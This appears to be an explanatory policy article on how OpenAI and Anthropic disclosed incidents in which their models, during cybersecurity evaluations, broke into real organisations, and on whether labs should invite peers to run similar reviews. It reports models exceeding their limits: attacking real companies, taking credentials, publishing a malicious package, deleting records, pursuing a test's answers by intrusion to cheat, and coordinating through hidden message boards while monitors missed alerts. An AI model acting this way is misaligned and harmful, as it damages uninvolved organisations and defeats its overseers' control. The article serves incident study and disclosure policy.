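# Voluntary Public Disclosure of AI Security Incidents, and Whether Labs Should Invite Their Peers to Run the Same Reviews

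## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

A company makes a voluntary public disclosure when it chooses to publish an account of a security incident involving an AI system it builds or runs. An AI security incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attacker using or targeting one, gains access or takes actions that nobody authorised. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). On 30 July, its competitor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported three break-ins from its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic also asked other AI labs, meaning the companies that develop the most capable models, to review their own tests in a similar way.

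Some people want labs to publish security incidents in detail and press their competitors to run the same reviews. Others would share most of the detail only with the labs, governments and organisations directly concerned. A third group wants the law to decide what companies must report. All of them rely on the same few facts, most of which come from the companies.

### How developers test a model for hacking skill

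A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to get in. Developers run these tests before release to help decide which protections the released model needs, since the same skill helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, and has since added other sets, some of which require the model to find previously unreported weaknesses. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit software flaws, when its models reached Hugging Face.

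Many of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, which human security experts also use for training. The tester writes a fictional scenario, hides secret information (the flag) on another machine in the network, and instructs the model to break in and fetch it, leaving the method up to the model. An evaluation run is one attempt at one task, and its transcript records what the model wrote and did, including the reasoning text that current models produce before they act. Transcripts can be very long. Anthropic later estimated that each run behind its incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

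Testers remove protections that models have in public use. The main one is the classifier, a program that checks a model's inputs and outputs in real time and blocks forbidden work such as writing malware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that evaluators remove it because they need to measure what the underlying model can do, which they can't do if a filter blocks the attempt. OpenAI ran its test without the classifiers that guard its public products, and with models it had set to refuse fewer hacking requests than usual. Anthropic's models also had no classifiers, but they kept their safety training.

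Such tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can act freely without affecting real systems. Some sandboxes have no internet connection, but OpenAI's had a narrow one through an internal server from which the models could install software packages. With the classifiers off, safety depends heavily on the sandbox's isolation. Anthropic wrote in July that testing without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and at the end of August it conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It added that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to cause such problems, because they favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

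### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A company that discovers an incident can disclose it publicly, so that anyone can read the account, or report it confidentially to a government body, a trusted intermediary or selected peers. It can also notify the people or organisations affected, so that they can change their passwords, close the gap and look for damage. It can do any one of these without the others, for instance by warning a victim without publishing anything.

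On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), about an intrusion it had found earlier that week. The company wrote that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and would contact any affected partners or customers directly. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and similar keys). An autonomous AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps, had carried out the entire attack, and the log of its activity contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know whose model the agent used.

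Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had carried out the attack, including the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models had been looking for the solutions to ExploitGym and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in a longer report at the end of the month, judging the whole intrusion to be "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the press that the agent's sophistication had already led the company to suspect a frontier lab, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

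In its 21 July statement, OpenAI called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them early "to help defenders understand what happened" and to give people a better idea of what models can now do. It promised more detail once its investigation was complete, and amended the statement twice in the meantime. On 28 July it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other public services during the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public, which it had since deactivated and locked away. On 29 July it announced that two outside organisations, METR (which evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

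Some facts came out only because more than one company was publishing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared what the two companies had published by the end of July. Hugging Face, the victim, had produced 23 printed pages, and OpenAI, which developed the models, had produced seven bullet points. OpenAI's bullet points named the software through which the models had reached the internet, which the longer report had left out. Hugging Face now disclosed that Anthropic had made the commercial models it first tried to use for its investigation, which had refused much of the work on safety grounds. After a cloud company, Modal Labs, said that the agent had accessed its systems, Hugging Face revised its report to clarify that the agent had used a program a Modal customer had left open and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

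The accounts of who detected what need careful reading, because they could easily suggest that both companies caught the same attack independently. Hugging Face wrote that its own monitoring had raised the alarm. In the part of its 21 July statement that describes the break-in, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A few lines later, it wrote that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its side when the two teams made contact.

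According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's post, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody there yet connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

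OpenAI caught its models itself, but the activity it caught was on its own infrastructure and, it says, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. OpenAI concedes in the same report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic began a retrospective review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, which it gave as the reason. Reviewers searched past transcripts and logs for incidents that had gone unnoticed at the time. On the first day they found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet from a test that should have been isolated from it, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents. Anthropic notified the organisations concerned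 on Monday 27 July and published its findings on Thursday 30 July.

All three incidents happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, stress-tests future models for security risks on behalf of the leading labs. OpenAI and Meta also reported that models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a live connection open without either company knowing. Irregular has since written that internet access was "unintentionally made available", as quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic's post did not explain who had misunderstood what.

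Anthropic contacted Irregular on the same Monday that it contacted the three organisations the models had broken into. By the time of publication it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third. In September it wrote that it had notified everyone affected.

The reviewers searched 141,006 evaluation runs, and the three incidents account for six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the total, because a count of incidents gives no rate without it. The rate is easy to misread, however, because the total covers runs in which Claude *could have* obtained internet access. Anthropic did not say in how many of them the connection was open, or in how many Claude used it. If Claude got online in only a small number of runs, it attacked real systems in far more than one in 23,500 of those. Greg Casar,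 a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in August what period, which models and which kinds of test the figure covered. In a second letter, of 2 September, Casar (2026) listed this among the questions that the company had not fully answered.

### What the models did

The first incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, in four runs of one task. Irregular had invented a target company that shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the invented target, it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning text but did not stop for that reason.

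In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing to the real internet was "NOT okay", but it later concluded that its environment was simulated.

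An internal research model that Anthropic did not name caused the third incident. When it could not reach its intended target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. Later in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, and it ended the attack.

The models got in without rare skill, through weak passwords, services that required no password and similar lapses. Anthropic reported no case in which a model found a complex or unknown flaw, and no sign that a model had pursued a goal other than the flag. A model that stays on task is less worrying than one with plans of its own, but a great many organisations would fail to stop an intrusion that uses basic techniques, as the silence of the two victims shows.

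### What the post contains and what it leaves out

Anthropic published a long narrative that gave the number of runs, the date of each step in its response, the names of two of the three models and of its testing partner, Irregular, and the cause of the open connection. It also described the models' reasoning at the points where they went on or stopped. Anthropic wrote that several measures on its side or Irregular's could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs live, and reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly. It thought Claude would probably never have gone online if the instructions had stated which systems were off limits. It also judged that Mythos 5 went further to publish its package than a well-behaved model should have, whatever the model took its surroundings to be.

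Anthropic's July account does not name the three victims. Anthropic also withheld nearly all the transcripts, saying it could not yet release them because it had to protect the affected organisations. The exception was a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident, which it promised within a week. On 2 September, Casar was still complaining that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. Later that month, Anthropic announced the public release of the PyPI transcript with a longer assessment. The July account dates only the earliest incident, to April, and *Incident 1628*, the AI Incident Database's public entry on the PyPI case, notes that the company gave no date for that case. The account also does not mention that Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to its victim, which the September assessment reported.

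OpenAI made much the same choices about what to disclose. It named Hugging Face, which had already gone public, but not the owners of the four other services, whom it promised to notify directly. Both companies also gave third parties information that they did not make public at the time. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the vendor, and Anthropic gave technical indicators to the team that runs PyPI. Anthropic did not mention a report to any government body in its post, whereas Hugging Face had mentioned its own report to the police in its first announcement.

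Withholding a victim's name is easy to defend, since the victim did nothing to invite attention and may still be vulnerable. Withholding the transcripts is harder to defend. Anthropic stated that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked everything that happened, and Casar correctly objected that no outsider could test this while the logs stayed private. The post is detailed, but almost all of the detail is Anthropic's interpretation of records that only Anthropic and its partner had seen. The company did say it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

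### How Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI

Near the end of the post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed four ways in which its own incidents were "otherwise quite different".

The first was how the incidents were discovered. Anthropic found its incidents before the victims noticed, whereas in Hugging Face's case the victim raised the alarm. Anthropic called the review proactive, but it also wrote that the review was a response to a competitor's bad news, and the review came about three months after the earliest incidents. Casar wrote in his letter that nothing he had seen suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

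The second contrast was that OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from isolation, while Claude had used access that was already open. This is the best supported of the four contrasts, because OpenAI's own statements back it up. It was also the one that the press had the most trouble reporting accurately. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their testing environment. Fortune printed an Associated Press report, Chan (2026), under the headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, which Anthropic's account contradicts.

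Anthropic's third claim was that the incidents were closer to a failure of operations and of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and its test) than to a failure of alignment, which would mean that the model's own tendencies were at fault. It argued that the models had been misinformed and "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones, though it noted that the line between the two kinds of failure is not perfectly sharp. Evidence in the same post already weakened this explanation, since Opus 4.7 had carried on in all four runs after its reasoning identified the target as real. In September the company largely withdrew the explanation.

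The last item in Anthropic's list of contrasts was that its most recent model had stopped when it found itself in a real environment. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic described the three cases as isolated, noted that they were not a controlled comparison, and said it would need more tests before it could be confident that newer models behave better. The list omits these reservations and leads straight into an expression of "cautious optimism".

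All four contrasts favour Anthropic, though they may still be true. Readers trying to learn from both incidents need to know that one began with a software flaw and the other with a misconfigured connection, because the remedies differ. But the passage seems inconsistent with another in which Anthropic invoked the blameless postmortem, an engineering term for a review that looks for causes without assigning fault, so that people will be frank about mistakes. Anthropic wrote there that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By then it had already attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with a partner, Irregular, which it named. Irregular did not object in public. It told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's collaboration and transparency, and Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations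 during testing*, quotes it as calling for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

### The invitation to other labs

A peer invitation is a lab's public request that other developers run a similar review of their own systems. At the top of its post, Anthropic wrote, "We encourage other AI labs to perform similar reviews." It repeated the sentence almost word for word in the section on lessons, right after saying that the infrastructure of outside testing firms needs closer monitoring and stronger protection. It then called for a wider conversation about how to test powerful agents safely and realistically.

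Anthropic did not define "similar", which leaves the scope of its request unclear. Its own review covered cybersecurity evaluations in which a model could have reached the internet. The position of the second request suggests that it had tests run with outside vendors in mind, but a lab that took the danger seriously might also search its training runs or its own staff's use of unreleased models. A willing competitor also could not copy the method, because the post gives the number of transcripts but does not describe how they were searched. Anthropic did not explain until September that it had relied on an agentic search, meaning a search by AI agents, and that this had missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

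Anthropic set no deadline for its request, addressed it to nobody by name and did not ask for a reply. Most importantly, it encouraged other labs to *perform* reviews but did not say whether they should publish the results, state how many runs they had searched, or inform a government. OpenAI had asked for even less in its statement of 21 July. It did not ask other developers to examine their records, and only encouraged "other defenders" to apply for access to its models and use them to strengthen their own security.

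Anthropic's request is loose enough to be easy to accept, which may help with competitors who have no obligation to Anthropic. But a lab that searched its records, found a break-in, warned the victim privately and published nothing would have done everything Anthropic asked. Outsiders could not distinguish that lab from one that had searched and found nothing, or from one that had never searched.

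## The case for publishing details and inviting other labs to look

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for far more than either lab had offered to publish. On 25 July, according to The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’*, he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the traces, or step-by-step records, of the agents that had attacked his company, "so the entire research community can study what happened". He also asked for $100 million in computing power to build defences. He had already given his reason in a statement that OpenAI printed in its announcement: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

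Delangue stood to gain from his proposal, because his company depends on people sharing models openly and the computing power would have gone to its users. Others asked only for the details. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner wanted OpenAI to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that the whole industry should prepare for more such events.

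The labs gave their own reasons. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry" and that it hoped to help other developers contain and monitor their models. It had also presented its findings at Black Hat, a security conference. Anthropic had called for a wider discussion of how to test powerful agents.

These statements contain four arguments. Labs use the same vendors, tools and test designs, so one lab's fault may also be another's. Serious incidents are too rare for any lab to learn much from its own. Outsiders can't check a company's explanation without details. Defenders and victims can't search for an intrusion without knowing what it looks like.

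### Shared vendors, tools and test designs

If two labs hire the same testing firm, a mistake in the firm's setup can affect them both. All three of Anthropic's July incidents happened in environments belonging to Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI and Meta. Labs can also share software. OpenAI's models got online by using flaws in Artifactory, a package storage server developed by another company, JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which could then fix them for its other customers. But even with the fix, those customers would not know whether their own models had already used the flaws. They need to know that this has happened elsewhere so that they can check.

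Test designs also spread between labs. A paper describing ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, came out on 11 May (Willison, 2026), so other developers could read how it worked. Many labs give their models the same kind of instruction, to reach a target by whatever means they can find.

Comparing the detailed accounts suggests a common trigger, which is that the model could not get something its task required. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model attacked a real company after it failed to reach its fictional target. In the PyPI case, the fictional company's setup instructions called for a software package that did not exist. OpenAI's report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May linked to files it could not open, and tried to break through Artifactory to get them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building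 Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a later case at Anthropic, in which a practice copy of a US government form failed to load and the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website.

These few cases show little about how often a missing target leads to trouble, since nobody has published the runs in which a model met the same obstacle and gave up. But another lab could use the pattern immediately by searching its records for runs in which the model could not reach its target. Labs would not have known to do that search from a short announcement that a model had escaped from a test.

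*Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that some security researchers blamed the Hugging Face attack on a badly configured test environment. If they are right, the case for an industry-wide response is weaker. But a configuration mistake also concerns other companies if they rely on the same supplier or make the same assumptions. Anthropic looked for something like OpenAI's escape and found an open connection instead, so a warning can help even a lab with a different fault.

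### Whether competitors already warn each other

Public disclosure would matter less if developers routinely told one another about problems in private. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to reports of flaws in AI systems. They compared 12 reporting systems, including forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, security bodies and public incident databases, and recorded what people could report, what information each form collected and what the recipient did with it. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of whom worked for AI developers.

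The paper found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. Yet eight of the 12 systems had some process for passing reports to others, such as affected suppliers or governments, including Anthropic's form, Google's and one of OpenAI's two. The paper attributes the lack of sharing to competitive incentives. As a result, someone who discovers a flaw that affects several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, often on forms that require different information.

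The study has limits as evidence about the July incidents. It concerns reports that outsiders send to developers, mostly about systems already in use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing events in their own tests. Comparing forms could miss private exchanges between two security teams, and the researchers did not measure the competitive motive they described. They were also developing a reporting tool that can send one report to several recipients. Still, a company that does not pass on an outsider's warning seems unlikely to tell a rival about its own mistakes. If that is right, publication may be the main way one lab learns of another's incidents.

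### What a single lab can learn from rare events

Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. (The figure of one in 23,500 given earlier counts the six runs involved, rather than the three incidents.) Suppose that a smaller lab has records of 10,000 comparable runs, that each run has the same chance of causing an incident, and that the runs are independent of one another. The probability that the lab finds nothing is

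(1 − 1/47,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.81.

Four times out of five, then, it would search its records and see no sign of a problem. If five such labs combined their results, they would have 50,000 runs, and the probability of at least one incident among them would be

1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.65.

If incidents occurred at Anthropic's rate, a lab would need to search about 141,000 runs, nearly the same number Anthropic searched, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding no incidents in 10,000 runs is therefore weak reassurance. Even if incidents occurred once in every 3,300 runs, 14 times Anthropic's rate, a search of 10,000 runs would still find none about one time in 20.

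These numbers only illustrate the argument. The rate is estimated from only three incidents, and a standard 95% interval runs from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Over that range, the chance that the five labs find anything goes from 0.20 to 0.96. The rate also depends on the test environment: for incidents of this kind, it should be close to zero at a lab whose sandboxes have no internet connection, but could be much higher at a lab using a misconfigured environment.

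The independence assumption is worse, because the same causes kept recurring. Four of the six runs involved the same task and the same victim, and all six took place in one vendor's environments. Suppose the five labs all use one vendor, which has an even chance of having left a connection open. If the connection is open, every run is twice as likely to cause an incident as in the first calculation, and if it is closed, no run can cause one. The average rate is the same as before, but the probability that the five labs find at least one incident falls from 0.65 to 0.44.

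A shared cause therefore weakens the case for pooling records, but it makes one lab's warning more valuable to the rest. In the same example, each lab starts with a 17% chance of finding an incident in its own 10,000 runs. An incident at one lab shows that the connection was open, which raises the chance for each of the others to 35%, so the lab that finds it has good reason to tell them promptly.

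Hoefer makes the same case without the arithmetic. He writes that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, but a collection "starts to reveal patterns". He wants the collection to include near-misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. A near-miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent's failed attempt to break through Artifactory on 8 May is a good candidate. Near-misses should also be more common than incidents, so a lab that counted them would have more to learn from.

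Hoefer was writing about reports to US federal agencies, however, and the argument from rarity does not by itself justify making those reports public. A government body or a trusted intermediary could collect them and share the lessons, as confidential reporting schemes in aviation do.

### Checking a company's explanation

Outsiders need details to judge whether a company has correctly explained what went wrong. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Forlini reported that several specialists thought they could not yet judge OpenAI's explanation. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking, or whether the agents working under it had drifted from its aims. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, posted 13 points to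 investigate, including whether the two models had colluded.

OpenAI's fuller account in August changed the story considerably. The July statement had described models finding an unknown flaw and using it to get out, which made the attack look mainly like a case of models being more capable than expected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused instead on an earlier warning described in the August report. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but those on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

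The report describes other warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI took a compromised Artifactory server offline on 5 July but resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the message board's significance at the time.

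A lab that knew only the July version might have checked its software for unknown flaws and thought that was enough. The August version also gives it reason to ask how its own staff respond to odd alerts and who has the authority to stop a test. OpenAI is the source for all of this, but it had little apparent reason to invent such embarrassing admissions.

A summary, however candid, leaves the company to decide which events matter, so Delangue asked for the traces themselves. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them when Jacobs wrote. Even the researchers who think the cause was merely a bad configuration would need the traces to settle the matter.

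### What defenders and victims can use

In its first announcement, before it knew who had attacked it, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to review recent activity on their accounts. It also told other security teams to have a capable AI model ready to run on their own machines, in case commercial models refused to analyse an attack.

After Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July, the security company Elastic compared each stage of the intrusion with its own detection rules, so that customers could switch on the relevant ones. Elastic claimed that its rules already covered this sort of behaviour, but it sells the product it was recommending, so its comparison should not be taken as an independent test. Still, neither Elastic nor a more sceptical reader could have made the comparison without the timeline.

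A lab that knows who its victims are can warn them privately, in more detail than it could publicly. Publication helps victims the lab cannot identify and organisations that may face a similar attack later. Anthropic's July post falls short here because it omits the name of the malicious PyPI package and the date it was available. Someone who feared that their computer was among the 15 that ran the package could not have checked from the post alone.

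### How an invitation changes the question

A lab that discloses an incident tells other labs that something happened, and by inviting them to look, it also asks them to find out whether it happened to them. Without that invitation, another lab can answer questions by saying, perhaps honestly, that it knows of no incident. Anthropic could have truthfully said so on 22 July, the day before it began the review that found three incidents.

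Asking a lab whether it has looked for incidents is more useful, because the lab knows the answer whether or not it has found any. Delangue thought labs should be looking anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) quotes him as unsure why frontier labs did not analyse their agents' logs and traces, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". The speed of Anthropic's review suggests that a first search is not a great burden for a company with AI agents to help, though Anthropic's review missed an incident.

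A lab that answers yes has told the public very little. It may have searched a week of records or two years, and it may have counted only attacks on other companies or any use of the internet. A reader needs five details to repeat a review or to judge whether a second one is comparable. Anthropic supplied some of them in July.

| Detail | Why another lab needs it | What Anthropic gave in July |
|---|---|---|
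| Search criteria | To look for the same kind of event | The aim: evidence that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. No search method or terms |
| Period | To know which records the search left out | The dates of the review, and April for the earliest incidents. No start or end date for the records |
| Systems covered | To match models, tests and vendors | Cybersecurity evaluations, the models involved and the vendor. No full list of the models and tests searched |
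| Denominator | To turn a count into a rate | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. No breakdown |
| Confirmation of hits | To separate real intrusions from simulated ones | A description of each confirmed incident. No account of how reviewers confirmed them or how many suspected cases they rejected |

The search criteria matter because an obvious search can miss the event. A lab that looked only for models exploiting a software flaw to get out would have missed all three of Anthropic's incidents, since the connection was already open. Confirming what happened is just as important, because the model may be wrong about where it is. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that somebody had staged them. Reviewers who relied on the model's reasoning could have classified a real intrusion as simulated, so they also need network records or someone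 who can check who owns the target.

A fuller account would also estimate how many incidents the search probably missed. One way to do this is to plant known examples among the records and count how many the reviewers find. The July post included no such estimate.

### Whether a vague request has any force

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic gave up nothing by issuing the invitation and that no other lab has to accept it. Other labs may be glad to ignore it because it came from a competitor, and it let Anthropic appear responsible in the same post where it admitted three break-ins.

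Supporters can reply that a public request sets an expectation that other people can then press labs to meet. Journalists can ask each lab whether it has searched and how many runs the search covered. Companies that buy AI models can ask the same questions in the security checks they already make before signing a contract. Legislators can ask in a letter or at a hearing. None of them needs a lab's permission to ask, and journalists can report any refusal to answer.

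Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. On 23 July journalists questioned Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about the Hugging Face attack, and Forlini reports that he dodged their questions. The next day, as calls for more detail grew, an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report "for everyone". The company had already promised to share more when it finished investigating, so the journalists may only have made its commitment firmer and more public. The report came out in August. The traces that Delangue wanted are a less encouraging example, because OpenAI had never offered them.

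Legislators also used what the labs had published. Representative Greg Casar could question Anthropic so precisely about the runs it searched only because the company had published their number. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but the attack did not prompt the bill. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The bill would require reports only of events outside structured testing, so it would not have required a report of the attack its sponsors cited.

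In all these cases, people were pressing a company about an incident it had already admitted. The invitation would do more if they put the same questions to labs that had admitted nothing, and their questions would be more effective if Anthropic had asked other labs for the five details as well as the review.

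## The case for saying less in public

The details that would let another lab repeat a review are often the ones a company has most reason to withhold. Most people who want less in public would still have a lab publish a short summary and give the rest to a regulator, or to an outside evaluator that has agreed to keep it confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for the models that labs use internally. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on what a security report about an AI agent should contain. Neither paper tests its proposals, but both treat disclosing too much as a serious risk.

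Hoefer supports incident reporting but admits that reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Another lab could learn from these details, but an attacker, a competitor or a lawyer suing the company could also use them.

### What attackers can learn

Security researchers have long disagreed about how to disclose software flaws. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker first, so that it can prepare a patch (an update that removes the flaw) before attackers hear about it. Full disclosure warns users sooner, but it also informs attackers.

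*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, which raise an alert when network traffic looks like an attack. Full disclosure increased the risk of a first attack, and attacks on fully disclosed flaws spread faster and further among the potential targets.

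The total number of attacks was about the same, however, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws both started and ended earlier. Writing for the London School of Economics, the two researchers took the earlier end as a sign that firms had put defences in place sooner, since attackers give up a method that no longer works. They told readers not to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The finders of the flaws, rather than the researchers, chose which ones to publish, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

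Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found more support for publication. They estimated how often attackers targeted a flaw while it was secret, after it became public and after a patch came out. On average, flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks. After allowing for the passage of time, they found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Releasing a patch reduced attacks if the flaw was already known but caused a spike if it was not, probably because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw before many users have installed it.

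Supporters of full disclosure also expect publicity to make software companies work faster. In a 2010 paper on patch releases, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalyses software data, plotted their data from 2001 to 2003 and found that a simple comparison did not fit the popular belief that disclosure speeds up patching. Both results can be right, because only the paper's estimate adjusts for differences between flaws. Kenna Security, which sells products for managing software flaws, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws and found that publishing attack code before a patch existed created no urgency to fix the problem, according to a press release carried by TMCnet (2020). Publishing working attack code goes much further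 than either lab went in July.

The best evidence that publication is dangerous comes from Mitra and Ransbotham, who found that it led to earlier attacks but not to more of them. Earlier attacks still harm a firm that can't install a patch quickly.

These studies are a good guide to incidents that involve flaws in widely used software, such as the Artifactory flaws. OpenAI was right to report those flaws to JFrog. An attacker who read a full description before the patch came out could have used it against JFrog's other customers.

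The studies are a much poorer guide to Anthropic's incidents, which began with a misconfiguration. Nobody could use a description of Irregular's open connection to attack an unrelated company, and attackers already look for weak passwords. No software maker needed time to write a patch, which is the usual reason for delaying disclosure. The victims did need time to change their passwords, but the lab could give them that time by withholding their names.

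Information about a lab's defences deserves more caution. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch particular violations. They think a lab can usually describe its training safely, but that details of its monitoring, or of its tests of that monitoring, could reveal gaps. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knows what a reporting scheme looks for can design an attack that never appears in a report. They also warn that an agent may alter its own logs if someone has compromised it or programmed it to do so.

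This argument applies only partly to the search criteria another lab would need. A search of past records covers finished runs, so publishing the criteria can't help a model evade that search. But it could help a model evade detection in future runs if the lab uses the same rules for live monitoring. A lab can reduce this risk by publishing the kind of evidence it looked for and keeping the exact rules private. In September Anthropic did roughly this for a later, wider search. It wrote that a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, and that Claude then reviewed the transcripts the scan flagged.

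Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a greater effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers choose moments when security staff are busy. A successful peer invitation would tend to create such a moment, because several labs would publish within a few weeks. If their reports described flaws that attackers could reuse, the labs would have a good reason to coordinate with the software makers before publishing. A run of reports about weak passwords and open connections would need much less care.

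### Organisations that did not choose to be involved

Anthropic said it withheld transcripts to protect the affected organisations. That reason is credible, because a company that has suffered a break-in may not want anyone to know. A full transcript of Anthropic's most serious incident would also contain much of what the model took from the victim and the steps for getting in.

Removing the passwords and the victim's name may not be enough to protect the victim. Anthropic's account of the PyPI incident describes a security company whose scanner routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. Someone who knew that business well could probably narrow it down to a few companies. Anthropic also wrote that it believed the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. That could embarrass the company in front of its customers, even though its only part in the incident was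 running the scanner.

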